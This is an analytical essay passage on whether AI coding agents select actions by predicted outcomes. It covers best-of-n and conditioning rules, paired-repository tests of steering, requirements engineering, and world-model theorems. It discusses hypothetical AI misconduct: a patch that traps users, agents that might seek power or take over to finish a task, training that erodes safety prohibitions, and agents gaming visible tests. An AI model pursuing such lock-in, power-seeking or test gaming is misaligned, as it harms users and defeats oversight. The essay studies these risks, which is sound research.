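The formula also describes an ideal end point that real training may never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. The amount of pressure then depends on when the developer stops. Some limit is desirable, according to the paper, because people mostly do not want the results they ask for to be maximized without bound.

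A high exponent can bring up patches that nobody has ever seen the model write, unless their prior chance is exactly zero. Suppose the prior chance of C were one in a million, so that a thousand tests of the original model would almost certainly not have produced it. Conditioning on rising usage would raise that chance to about two or three in a million, and an exponent of 5 would raise it to about one in 10,000. With an exponent of 20, C would make up 98 percent of the patches that ship.

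The derivation does not require c to be a single patch. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for entire trajectories (everything an agent does and sees from start to finish). If c is a series of releases and the good result is high revenue in five years, the rule raises the weight of any series that leads there, including the plan to lock users in with patch C and charge them later. Conditioning on a distant result can thus produce outcome-directed plans even if no component of the system searches for them step by step.

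### Drawing several patches and keeping the best

Best-of-n needs no training and no formula. The model writes n patches, a scorer ranks them, and the top-ranked one ships. If the scorer ranks by usage, C ships whenever it is among the n patches. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 19 percent for n = 4, 56 percent for n = 16 and 84 percent for n = 36. Best-of-n with 36 patches is therefore about as likely to ship C as the fifth-power rule.

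The two rules differ. Best-of-36 almost never ships A, because all 36 drafts would have to be A, while the fifth-power rule still ships it 9 percent of the time. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it would treat C the same way if its chance of raising usage were 0.36 instead of 0.80. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a version with a second parameter that makes the choice among the n drafts partly random. When this parameter is zero, the method gives the same results as the original model.

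Researchers often use the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n to report how far best-of-n moves a model, measured as KL divergence. For n = 36 the formula gives 2.61, but the true value in the example is 2.31. The gap grows with n because the divergence cannot exceed ln 20 (about 3.0), its value when C ships every time, while the formula keeps rising (to 5.9 for n = 1,000). *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows with another example that the gap can be arbitrarily large. The number of drafts is therefore a poor measure of how much a system's behaviour has changed, particularly when it has few distinct outputs to choose from.

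Best-of-n is much less likely than a high exponent to produce very rare patches. If C had a prior probability of one in a million, the maintainer would need about 700,000 drafts for an even chance of seeing it at least once.

### A planner that filters and then maximizes

Real systems can combine these rules. Madapathi's motivating case is an AI agent that writes a database migration, a script that changes how a database is organized. The script is valid and does what the user asked, but it silently removes a constraint that other services rely on. His planner is meant to catch such effects before they happen. For each candidate action it

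1. simulates the next three steps with a forward model, a predictor of what state follows from an action,
2. discards the candidate if the simulation violates a safety condition at any step,
3. defers to someone else if no candidate is left,
4. and otherwise picks the remaining candidate with the highest predicted value for the goal.

If breakage is the safety condition and usage is the goal, this rule ships B out of the three patches at a threshold of 0.95 and defers at 0.98. At 0.85, both B and C pass, and it ships C. Moderately loosening the safety condition therefore changes the choice from the most cautious patch to the one that traps users. The filter limits the maximizer only on the effects that someone wrote into it.

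Madapathi tested the planner in seven artificial worlds of 10 or 20 variables linked by known equations, not on real databases or with language models. He kept the selection rule fixed and varied the predictor, the reverse of the table of selection rules. In each episode the planner had six candidate actions, and in a quarter of the episodes none of them was safe. A planner that assumed its actions had no effect violated the safety condition in 27 to 39 percent of episodes, depending on the world. A planner that used the true equations still violated it in 3.7 to 16 percent, because it started from noisy measurements and the worlds were partly random.

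The best learned predictor had a separate small network for each variable and learned which variables influence which. In the 10-variable worlds it left 25 percent of the gap between those two planners open, compared with 31 percent for the best conventional predictor, a difference within the noise. In the 20-variable worlds it left 41 percent, compared with 53 percent. Madapathi had claimed a 36-fold reduction in violations in an earlier version of the work, but withdrew the claim after finding that the model had learned no causal links and that the task tested only the direct effects of actions. A planner that consults a forecast may therefore look safe because its test was easy, even though its predictor misses indirect effects.

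### Two repositories that differ only downstream

The selection rule was known in all these cases. If an AI coding system's rule is unknown, one has to infer it from the system's behaviour. The test by Kenton and colleagues used to distinguish the two maintainers of patch C can be adapted for this.

The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares of icy floor. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, and the mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so going right gets it the cheese 70 percent of the time. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has had enough trials to learn this, it goes left. The mouse also adapts to the ice, and should aim away from the cheese if slipping becomes more likely than not. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice, which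 shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

A coding version needs two repositories with the same code, documented contract and tests, but a different folder describing the programs that depend on the code. In one repository, many of those programs search the text of error messages, so patch A has a 0.80 chance of breaking nothing. In the other, they read a numeric error code that none of the patches changes, so the chance for A is 0.99. The forecasts for patches B and C are the same in both. The tester repeatedly asks the system for a fix in each repository and, in separate runs, asks it to forecast what patch A would do.

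A pure forecaster changes its report and not its patch. A system that steers by breakage changes its patch too. If neither changes, the system has probably not noticed the difference, and the result says nothing about steering. The selection rules from the example would ship A this often (in percent):

| Rule | Wording repository | Number repository |
|---|---|---|
| Anything that meets the contract | 70 | 70 |
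| Veto below 0.95 | 0 | 74 |
| Condition on no breakage | 66 | 71 |
| Same, with the likelihood to the tenth power | 27 | 76 |
| Maximize the chance of rising usage | 0 | 0 |

The veto changes its patch, so by this test even a simple safety filter steers, though only away from breakage. Plain conditioning is very hard to detect. The tester would need about 1,600 runs in each repository to have an 80 percent chance of finding a shift from 66 to 71 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. Fewer than 20 would be enough to detect the tenth-power rule. A small experiment that finds no effect therefore rules out strong steering but not weak steering.

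The system that maximizes usage is steering by an effect the tester didn't vary, so it ships C in both repositories and appears indifferent to consequences. Each pair of repositories can test only for steering by the effect that differs between them. To detect this system's steering, the tester needs another pair that differs in whether a rival library can read C's storage format.

### What confounds the test

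An instruction can produce the same result as a preference. If the request or a file of project guidelines says not to break dependants, a system that switches from A to B may be following that instruction. It is still choosing by outcomes, but the user specified the outcome. The tester can run the pair with the instruction, without it, or with one that says breakage doesn't matter, and see whether the patch changes accordingly. This doesn't remove instructions that developers have trained into the model, such as a general rule to be helpful, and without access to the training it may be impossible to tell these from a goal that nobody intended.

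Imitation is harder to exclude. A language model was trained on many repositories whose human maintainers were careful when dependants relied on error text. It may write a compatibility layer in the wording repository because such projects usually have one, without using any forecast about this project. One test is to make the habitual response harmful. Suppose the dependants' code shows that they crash if they receive both the old wording and the new, as patch B would send them. A system that chooses by predicted effects would not write B, but an imitator probably still would.

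The two repositories also differ in wording, and language models are sensitive to irrelevant wording. A third repository, whose folder differs just as much in wording but describes dependants with the same needs, shows how much the patches vary when those needs don't change.

The test also depends on what information the system has. The mouse could learn about the cheese over repeated trials, and Kenton and colleagues require that an agent be aware of the change before it sets its policy. A language model can learn of the change by reading, but only if it opens the folder. In the study of broken upgrades by Chen and colleagues, agents mostly did not consult the information available to them. Asking for a forecast first would ensure that the system is aware of the change, but it would also draw attention to breakage and might create the concern that the test is meant to detect. The forecasts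 should therefore come from separate runs.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues analyse actor-critic learning, a common design where a critic, trained only for accuracy, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. Together they choose actions for their effects, but someone who treated the critic as the only agent would miss this. A best-of-n coding system has the same structure. The model that writes the drafts may not be steering toward usage, and the scorer may only forecast it, yet together they ship C, so the tester has to test the whole system.

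### Measures of goal-directedness

The paired test gives a yes or a no for each effect. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a number instead. It defines a system as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system pursues the goal helps to predict what it does. The paper models pursuit with the formula for reward with a penalty, starting from an original policy that picks every action equally often. An action's predicted chance is proportional to exp(k × U), where U is how well the action serves the goal on average and k is how consistently the system pursues the goal. To calculate the number, one picks the k that best predicts the system's actual choices, averages the logarithms of the chances predicted for those choices, and subtracts the average that random guessing would have achieved.

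In the paper's example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best prediction of its direction has an average log probability of −0.50, and guessing evenly between the two directions has −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores zero. Unlike the exponent in the conditioning rule, the score doesn't depend on the scale of the goal, because doubling U halves the best k.

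Applying the measure to the three patches shows a weakness. If the goal is rising usage, the fifth-power system scores 0.56 out of a possible 1.10, but the system that ships whatever the model writes, regardless of usage, still scores 0.29. The model happens to write the patch with the lowest usage forecast most often, and the formula fits this with a negative k, as if the system were trying to keep users away. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure treats pursuing the opposite of a goal as equally goal-directed, and mention that one could add a minus sign. That would correct the direction, but the system would still appear to have a goal when it is only shipping the patch the model tends to write.

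It helps to compute the score over two repositories, the original and another in which the usage forecasts for A and C are swapped. The habit then no longer matches the goal, and its score falls below 0.01. The fifth-power system ships A in the new repository, and its score rises to 0.76. MacDermott and colleagues consider the lack of such variation the main drawback of their measure compared with the definition by Kenton and colleagues, and suggest that running the measure under interventions might fix this.

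The score also depends on which effects one chooses to measure. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly directed at producing its own output, so it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward the text of its patches. A system may also score low for breakage and usage while steering toward something else. For distant goals, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate state, the system must score at least as high for that state as for the outcome. A system that steers toward revenue in five years by way of users' stored data would therefore be detectable now from its effects on that data.

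A system may also fail to pursue a goal because it lacks the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by dividing the system's improvement over random behaviour by the improvement it could achieve with full use of its abilities. Picking one of the three patches at random gives a 0.89 chance of breaking nothing, and the best choice gives 0.97. If a system that can forecast breakage well is told to avoid it and reaches 0.93, it scores 0.04/0.08, or one half.

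"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025 on stacking blocks of unknown height. The models estimated a block's height well when that was the whole task. When it was a step in building a tower, every model took fewer measurements, and most then built worse towers than they were capable of. Urging one of them to "really go for it" helped only a little. These models are too old to show how the coding agents of late 2026 behave, but the method still applies. However, it measures only the pursuit of goals stated in the prompt, while the worrying case here is a system that pursues an effect nobody asked for.

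Since behaviour alone can mislead, some researchers also examine a system's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, combines such probes with controlled changes to an agent's environment. For the paired repositories, a probe might help show whether the system had registered that dependants read the error text, without asking it.

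Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any of this can be objective, mainly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs toward cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Similarly, a system that avoids patch A in the wording repository may be steering toward fewer broken programs, fewer complaints, or fewer requests to redo its work. A new pair of repositories could distinguish any two of these goals, but there will always be another candidate. They also object that the usual models contain a single agent in a passive environment, whereas the developers of dependent programs react to a release and may anticipate the next one.

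The objection is right about naming a system's ultimate goal, but a maintainer deciding whether to trust a coding system is asking only whether its patches change when a particular effect changes. The maintainer can test this by experiment for breakage, lock-in, or any other effect they can vary, even if nobody ever identifies that goal.

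## Whether competent programming requires choosing by outcomes

How far a good programmer has to choose by outcomes depends on the task. If the test with paired repositories shows that a coding system changes its patch when dependants need something different, its maintainer may be relieved, since a careful human colleague would do the same. But a programmer who worried about users' habits while writing a sorting function would mostly waste time. Software researchers worked out a precise way to describe this difference in the 1990s.

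### The machine and its environment

Michael Jackson, a British software researcher, distinguished the machine (a computer with its program) from the world where people use it. According to the excerpts that Verhoeff (2003) collected in *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, one finds out what a system does by looking at its "application domain", the parts of the world that affect the machine or that the machine affects. Pamela Zave, who developed the idea with him, writes that the environment is "the only thing" for requirements, not just the most important thing.

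Their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" explains how three kinds of statement fit together:

- The requirement, R, is a condition that the customer wants to hold in the environment.
- Domain knowledge, D, is what is true of the environment whatever the machine does.
- The specification, S, is what the machine must do at the points where it meets the environment.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, adds that S must tell an implementer enough to build the machine without any further knowledge of the environment. The analyst has succeeded if

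D, S ⊢ R,

which means that R follows logically from D and S together. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this to students as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. D and S must also be consistent, because anything at all follows from a contradiction.

Suppose a clinic wants every patient to hear about an appointment the day before it (R). The analyst knows that the phone network delivers texts within minutes, that the numbers in the clinic's records are correct, and that patients read their texts (D). The analyst then writes S: at nine each morning, text every patient whose record shows an appointment tomorrow. S refers only to records the machine can read and messages it can send. The machine can't control whether a patient hears about the appointment, and only D connects S to R.

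The words in R also need careful definition. If the clinic wants fewer missed appointments, someone has to decide whether a patient who arrives twenty minutes late has missed one. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that follows "Four Dark Corners", uses "designation" for the informal description that ties such a term to the environment. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey, repeats Zave and Jackson's warning that vague terms lead people to misread requirements.

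A program can meet S and still fail if D is false. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. Its designers wanted the spoilers, wing panels that help a plane brake, to open only on the ground. The software could not directly observe whether the plane was on the ground, so it checked the speed of the wheels and the load on the landing gear. One leg carried too little weight and the wheels were turning too slowly because they were sliding over water, so the software did not treat the plane as having landed. The spoilers opened about nine seconds late, the plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The code did what its designers had specified, but their assumption about how the wheels would behave was wrong in this landing. In *Engineering and Software Engineering*, Jackson thinks that most software failures, like this one, have causes other than a program's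 failure to meet its formal specification.

The formula also shows that the clinic's analyst has to choose by outcomes. To reduce missed appointments, she could specify a text message, a fee for patients who don't come, or double-booking, and she picks one by predicting what patients and doctors will do. If she learns that most patients ignore texts, D changes and she specifies phone calls instead. A programmer who has been given the specification for texts would write the same code whether or not patients ignore them. By the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, only the analyst is steering.

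Her steering is limited, though, because the clinic chose R and any S that satisfies the formula will do. She has no reason to keep searching for a specification that reduces missed appointments further. She might not steer at all if she copied the specification from another clinic, which would work as long as the same D held in both places.

### Five tasks in order of reach

Programming tasks differ in how much of this work they leave to the programmer. The table starts with the task whose target is closest to the code.

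| Task | What to predict | What to select for |
|---|---|---|
| Implement a fixed specification | What the code will do when it runs | Agreement with the specification |
| Fix a bug in a popular library | Which dependants rely on the old behaviour | A correct result with tolerable breakage |
| Retire an old interface | How fast users will move, and what would make them move | Few users left on the day of removal |
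| Handle an outage | What each intervention will do to live systems in the next few minutes | Working service without new damage |
| Decide what to build | What people will do with software that doesn't exist yet | A change in the world that somebody wants |

Implementing a specification can require very little foresight. A compiler, for example, translates a program into machine instructions with no information about who will run the result. A person or a language model implementing a specification does search a little, predicting what a loop will return and rewriting it if the answer is wrong. Arbital's definition of consequentialist reasoning is broad enough to include this search, but the programmer is choosing code by the value it returns, regardless of what happens after that.

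The date library's maintainer has to predict what a fix will break, but can use that prediction only to rule out patches and then choose the smallest one left. Some projects make this kind of check a standing rule. Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux kernel, insists that kernel changes must not break programs that run on it, and developers revert changes that do, even when the broken program relied on something it shouldn't have. The rule concerns outcomes but doesn't require developers to find the best one.

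Retiring an interface is different because success depends on what other people do. In 2014 Python's developers moved the end of support for Python 2 from 2015 to 2020 because so many users had not switched to Python 3. Deleting a function takes minutes. Most of the work is getting users to stop calling it first, and maintainers have to choose warnings, conversion tools and dates based on how they expect users to respond.

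Fixing an outage also aims at a result in the world and may require planning through several steps. In October 2021 a maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from one another and therefore from the internet. Engineers lost their usual remote access and had to enter the buildings. After reconnecting the network, they brought services back gradually, because power use had fallen by tens of megawatts at individual sites and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Each step made sense only because of the state it would lead to. Many outages are more routine, and engineers handle them with a runbook, a list of steps written after an earlier failure.

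Someone who decides what to build has to choose R itself. They cannot use tests or a contract to make that choice, because both come after it.

These tasks matter for AI coding systems because users often give the systems R instead of S. "Stop customers from abandoning their shopping carts" describes a state of the world, so the system has to supply the specification. It also has to guess the relevant domain knowledge unless someone has written it down. A checkout page that hides the button for emptying the cart might satisfy the formula and is consistent with the request, though the shop's owner would probably object. Users who make short requests like this leave the system to do the step at which human analysts steer, while users who write a detailed specification do that step themselves.

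### Whether the division survives Hyrum's law

In Jackson's account, an implementer needs to know nothing about the environment beyond what the specification S says. Hyrum's law seems to contradict this, because with enough users, some programs will depend on behavior the specification doesn't promise. Two implementers can therefore satisfy the same specification and still break different programs.

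If R follows from D and S, it also follows from D, S and any facts about the implementation, because adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. Every correct implementation then satisfies R. If some correct implementation breaks dependants, R does not follow from D and S. So for a requirement such as "existing programs keep working", the library's contract is not a specification in Jackson's sense, although its maintainers may treat it as one.

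A 2009 incident with the Linux kernel shows what can go wrong when an implementer follows the contract exactly. A piece of kernel code used a pointer (the address of some data) before checking that it was valid. The rules of the C language allow a compiler to assume that a program never uses an invalid pointer, so the compiler GCC deleted the check as unnecessary. Attackers could then exploit the programmer's mistake to take control of the machine, even though GCC had kept to its contract. The kernel's developers responded by turning off that optimization.

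Maintainers can close the gap between contract and requirement in three ways. They can extend S to include what people already rely on. Python dictionaries, which store key-value pairs, used to list their contents in no guaranteed order. A faster design in version 3.6 happened to keep the order in which items were added, and version 3.7 guaranteed that order. Maintainers can also weaken R. Go's developers promise that programs written to the language's specification will keep working, but exclude programs that depend on behaviour the specification leaves undefined. Finally, maintainers can change D by getting users to stop relying on behaviour that S doesn't guarantee.

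After any of these repairs, the implementer can go back to satisfying S without thinking about users. But someone had to choose the repair, which required predicting how it would affect users. Deriving S and implementing it are therefore still separate jobs, though the maintainer of a popular library often does both.

### Code that programmers choose for its effect on habits

Go's designers took the third route with maps, the language's version of dictionaries. Early specifications did not define the order in which a loop visits a map's contents, and the order differed between machines, so some tests always passed on one computer and failed on another. In Go 1, released in 2012, the designers deliberately made the order unpredictable, even between two runs of the same loop. A program that relied on the order would now fail while its author was still working on it. The designers also wanted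 freedom to improve how maps work internally.

Go 1.1 then came with a new implementation that, by mistake, did not randomize maps of eight or fewer entries. During the next two versions, people wrote programs that relied on the order of small maps and therefore worked only on some systems. Go 1.3 brought the randomness back to expose these programs. The episode supports the designers' forecast that documentation alone would not prevent people from relying on map order, although there was no control group.

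Programmers can also come to rely on the randomization itself. Some of Google's C++ hash tables, which store data in a similar way, scramble their order for the same reason. Google's engineers have found programs that use this order as a crude source of random numbers, and those programs would break if the order became predictable again.

GREASE, which David Benjamin of Google set out in the internet standards document RFC 8701 (2020), applies the same idea to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When a browser connects to a server, it lists the features it supports, each identified by a number. The server must ignore numbers it doesn't recognize, so that browsers can add features and still connect to old servers. Some servers dropped the connection instead, but nobody noticed while browsers sent only familiar numbers. By the time a new feature arrived, the faulty servers were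 too common to ignore.

RFC 8701 reserves a set of numbers that will never be assigned a meaning. A browser picks some at random and includes them in the lists of options it sends to a server. A correct server ignores them, and a faulty one fails immediately, usually while its developers are still testing it. The browser varies the numbers because, if it always sent the same one, a developer might program the server to ignore that value without fixing the fault. The numbers do nothing for the connection itself, and the browser sends them only for their effect on what server developers do.

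Some engineers go further and cause small failures on purpose. Chubby, a service that other Google systems use to coordinate, was so reliable that engineers built services that could not run without it. Google's reliability team began taking Chubby down deliberately in any quarter when real failures had not lowered its availability to the target. Engineers use a similar method when retiring an interface. Before GitHub stopped accepting passwords for Git operations in August 2021, it refused them for a few hours on days it had announced, so that anyone who had missed its emails would find out in time to switch.

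All of this is steering. If every Go programmer read the documentation and never relied on the order of a map, the designers would lose most of their reason for randomizing it. Steering people may sound worse than steering machines, but the designers had a narrow target and used one known mechanism, which they announced in the release notes, where anyone could object. An agent told to minimize the number of programs that rely on map order could look for other means, such as rewriting other people's programs without asking or making Go so unpleasant that programmers leave. People fear this open search over means from outcome-directed AI, and neither Go's designers nor Benjamin carried one out.

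Steering can still do harm when its target is narrow and its mechanism is known, as with patch C, the private storage format that traps users. Patch C differs from GREASE mainly in whom it serves and in whether the people affected would agree to it if they knew. A reviewer who wanted to allow GREASE and reject patch C would have to judge the target, since in both cases the programmer predicted users' behaviour and chose the code because of it.

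### The dispute over shaped cognition

If some programming tasks do require choosing by outcomes, an AI system that performs them might apply the same reasoning to everything. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, discusses a version of this concern in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He criticizes the prediction that AI systems will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity, saying that it mistakes "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. The prediction assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal in a clean consequentialist way, which he says does not match what Anthropic's researchers observe. He doesn't deny that models might come to seek power, and he gives what he considers a more robust account of how it could happen.

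Two readers argued about this passage online. The critic holds that power is useful for almost any goal, with many examples in economics, biology and computer security. In the critic's view, a system that never seeks power in any form would not be capable enough to do what people want. Even if someone built a capable one, someone else could build a stronger system without the restriction with relatively little effort.

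The defender gives the example of a programming agent, which might recognize that taking over the world would slightly raise its chance of finishing the software. The agent could find no flaw in the argument for doing so and still just write the code, because its training shaped it to do the kinds of things that produce good code, not to maximize the probability that the software gets written. The defender calls this "shaped cognition" and compares the agent to a person who finds an argument for seizing power logically sound but isn't moved by it. The defender thinks language models seem to work mostly this way and may continue to as they improve, but admits that the argument isn't strong enough to justify building a very powerful AI.

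The critic replies that it doesn't matter how any particular AI thinks, and that outcome-directed reasoning is powerful in itself. In the critic's view, this power is clearest in fierce competition with few limits on time or resources, not in ordinary settings where most people do well enough by habit. The defender had already granted that nobody could have put people on the Moon without such reasoning.

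Part of the critic's claim is true by simple logic. If thinking takes no time or compute, an agent that will consider every means does at least as well at its goal as one that rules some out, because it can always pick whatever the restricted agent would have picked. This doesn't establish how large the advantage is, which varies a great deal between tasks. If an agent can already write a correct sorting function, for example, controlling other people's computers doesn't help it with that task.

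Suppose training has left an agent with a one in a million chance of proposing some extreme plan that would certainly succeed. Under the conditioning rule, if ordinary coding succeeds 95 percent of the time, the exponent on the likelihood must reach about 270 before the agent is as likely to choose the extreme plan as the ordinary one, but if ordinary coding succeeds only 5 percent of the time, an exponent of 4.6 is enough. Although these numbers are invented, the defender's case seems strongest for tasks that normal methods already handle, and the critic's seems to get stronger when people ask for something that normal methods can rarely achieve.

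Thinking also takes time. An agent that considers ten possible actions at each of six steps has a million sequences to compare, while a trained habit produces one answer immediately. A commenter in the online discussion *consequentialism may cost you* makes this point about people. On the programming tasks with the least far-reaching effects, an agent that deliberated about the world before writing each line would probably do worse than one that didn't.

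The critic's claim that restricted systems will be outdone depends on what people measure. If a maintainer wants few users left on an old interface, the fastest way to reach that target could be to sabotage the interface. An unrestricted agent would win by that measure, but the maintainer also wanted the users to stay with the library and had not written this into R. Some of the advantage of unrestricted planning comes from such gaps between R and what people want. Commercial pressure may or may not reward that advantage anyway.

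Philosophers call the critic's premise the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and influence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines its leading defences and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. The thesis may still be true, but examples from markets and biology show only that power is often useful. A further argument is needed to show that a given coding agent would try to acquire it.

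The two sides may disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI system in mind. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), an online post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that such a system would differ systematically from today's language models, even if it came out of research on them. If so, the good behavior of current coding assistants is only weak evidence against the critic, though it is still good evidence about the assistants themselves, which is what someone choosing a tool for the date library needs.

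In the discussion *Context-dependent consequentialism*, one participant describes an agent between the two. It plans by outcomes but has ruled out a whole cluster of strategies, such as any that involve gaining control of more computer chips. The prohibition overrides the planning because it is as much a part of the agent's aims as the goal is. Such an agent is well suited to handling an outage. It could be allowed to restart servers, reroute traffic and undo recent releases in whatever order it predicts will work, but never to switch off a login check.

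The participants consider two objections: that training would select against such an agent, and that the agent would drop the prohibition after reflecting on it. Training would select against the agent only if breaking the prohibition scored better. If developers train it on simulated outages and score only how quickly service returns, switching off the login check may well score better, and training would then gradually remove the prohibition. Including the check in the score removes this pressure for login checks, but not for other ways of restoring service that the developers didn't think of. The second objection is harder to assess because it depends on how the agent would respond to arguments it hasn't yet considered.

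### What research on experts adds

The defender also cites research on expertise, but it only partly supports the claim that reasoning from consequences is error-prone in most established fields and a mark of novices, whereas experts immediately see the right thing to do. In the best-known model of skill, by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, novices follow fixed rules. People at the middle stage, called competence, typically plan deliberately, and experts rely on intuition. In this model, people learn to plan toward outcomes on the way to expertise and later need to do so less often.

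Experts also continue to use forecasts. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire crew commanders about difficult decisions and found that they rarely compared options. They recognized a type of situation, thought of one response, and imagined how it would play out. If they foresaw a problem, they changed the response or tried another. This resembles the veto rule for patches, in which habit supplies a candidate and a forecast can reject it. It gives the defender some support, since fire crews have to be highly competent and their commanders mostly did not maximize anything. But the commanders still used the imagined outcome to decide whether to go ahead.

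More deliberation can help experts too. In 2012 Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues compared the chess moves players first thought of with the ones they chose after thinking aloud. Both experts and weaker players improved their choices by deliberating, in easy and hard positions. Chess has a fixed goal and a complete set of rules, so it favours searching ahead more than most programming does. Even so, the result is evidence against the idea that experts gain nothing from considering consequences.

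Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of intuition, agreed in a 2009 paper on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through practice with good feedback. Implementing a specification meets both conditions, since a programmer sees within seconds whether the tests pass, and so does handling common outages. Deciding what to build meets neither very well, because results may take years to appear and many other things will have changed by then. It is plausible but not established that the same conditions apply to language models. If they do, training should produce reliable habits for writing well-tested code and much less reliable ones for decisions that affect lock-in or users' behaviour.

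This favours the critic to some extent, because habit is least reliable for tasks whose targets lie furthest beyond the code itself. But the conditions that make habits unreliable also make forecasts unreliable, and an elaborate plan based on guesses about users five years from now may do no better than intuition. Engineers in this position usually release something small and watch what people do with it. They still choose by outcomes, but commit to only one step at a time.

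How work is divided between people and coding systems may affect who has the necessary judgment. Drawing on the Dreyfus model, Rousse and Scapini (2026) describe in the *Journal of Expertise* a new kind of expert who directs AI systems and checks work that they might be unable to do alone. Rousse and Scapini warn that AI use so far seems to be eroding the entry-level jobs in which people used to acquire that judgment. An analyst who has never watched a correct program fail in a clinic may struggle to notice when a proposed specification rests on a false assumption about patients.

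## Whether a good enough predictor is already a planner

Anyone who chooses by outcomes, like the clinic's analyst, needs some forecast of what each option will lead to, and researchers have proved a version of this claim. A separate claim is that a system that forecasts well enough must also start choosing by outcomes. This claim rests on informal arguments and on experiments on the internals of neural networks.

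### From a capable agent to a model of its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. P is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, on every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

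By their Theorem 1, the agent's behaviour then determines an estimate of every transition probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.2, this is √(0.5/40), or about 0.11. An agent that handles 51-step goals at least 80 percent as well as the best possible agent must therefore encode, in some form, an estimate of roughly 0.4 to 0.6 for a transition whose true probability is 0.5. To guarantee an error of 0.01 at the same failure rate, the agent would have to handle goals of more than 6,000 steps.

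The proof uses bets. Suppose an agent has to restart a server ten times, and each restart fails with a chance that an observer does not know. The agent first presses one of two buttons. If it presses left, it succeeds when at most r restarts fail, and if it presses right, it succeeds when more than r fail. The choice of button doesn't affect the restarts, so a good agent presses the button for the likelier result. If restarts fail 30 percent of the time, the chance of at most two failures is 38 percent and the chance of at most three is 65 percent, so the agent will press right when r is 2 and left when r is 3. From this switch alone, the observer can work out that the failure chance is between about 26 and 36 percent. An imperfect agent may press the wrong button when the two results are almost equally likely, which makes the estimate less precise.

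Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The average error of the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Theorem 2 concerns agents that pursue only goals they must reach with their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour gives no information about the transition probabilities. To choose well, it needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so it may have an excellent model but doesn't need one. For example, a maintainer who always ships the patch least likely to break anything would pick patch B if the chances of breaking nothing were 0.80, 0.97 and 0.90 for A, B and C. The maintainer would also pick B if the chances were 0.08, 0.10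 and 0.09.

### Why the theorem does not run backwards

Theorem 1 shows that agents that meet its conditions have a model, but not that anything with a good model is an agent. For example, a printed table of the exact transition probabilities would be a model with no error, but it would not act. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

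The paper compares its result with two older ones. Planning uses a model and a goal to work out how to act. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a model and an agent's behaviour to work out the goal. The paper's method uses an agent's behaviour and goal to work out the model. A predictor supplies only the model, but adding a goal and a search for actions may take little work, since an accurate model can help achieve any well-defined goal without further practice.

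The assumptions also fit a software ecosystem poorly. The theorem requires transition probabilities that stay the same over time, but the unusual return type in ember-cli-qunit was harmless for almost three years and then stopped programs from installing. It requires that the agent can reach any state from any other, but after users have stored years of data in patch C's private format, later releases may be unable to return them to where they were. It also requires that the agent see the whole state, but a library's maintainer can't see the private programs that depend on it.

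Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last of these requirements and allows the agent to act partly at random, provided its failure rate is below one half. (At one half, it could choose between the buttons by tossing a coin.) But the goals still refer to the true state of the world, including parts the agent cannot see. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the rest. For example, a coding agent graded only on visible tests can score perfectly without any model of the private programs its patches break.

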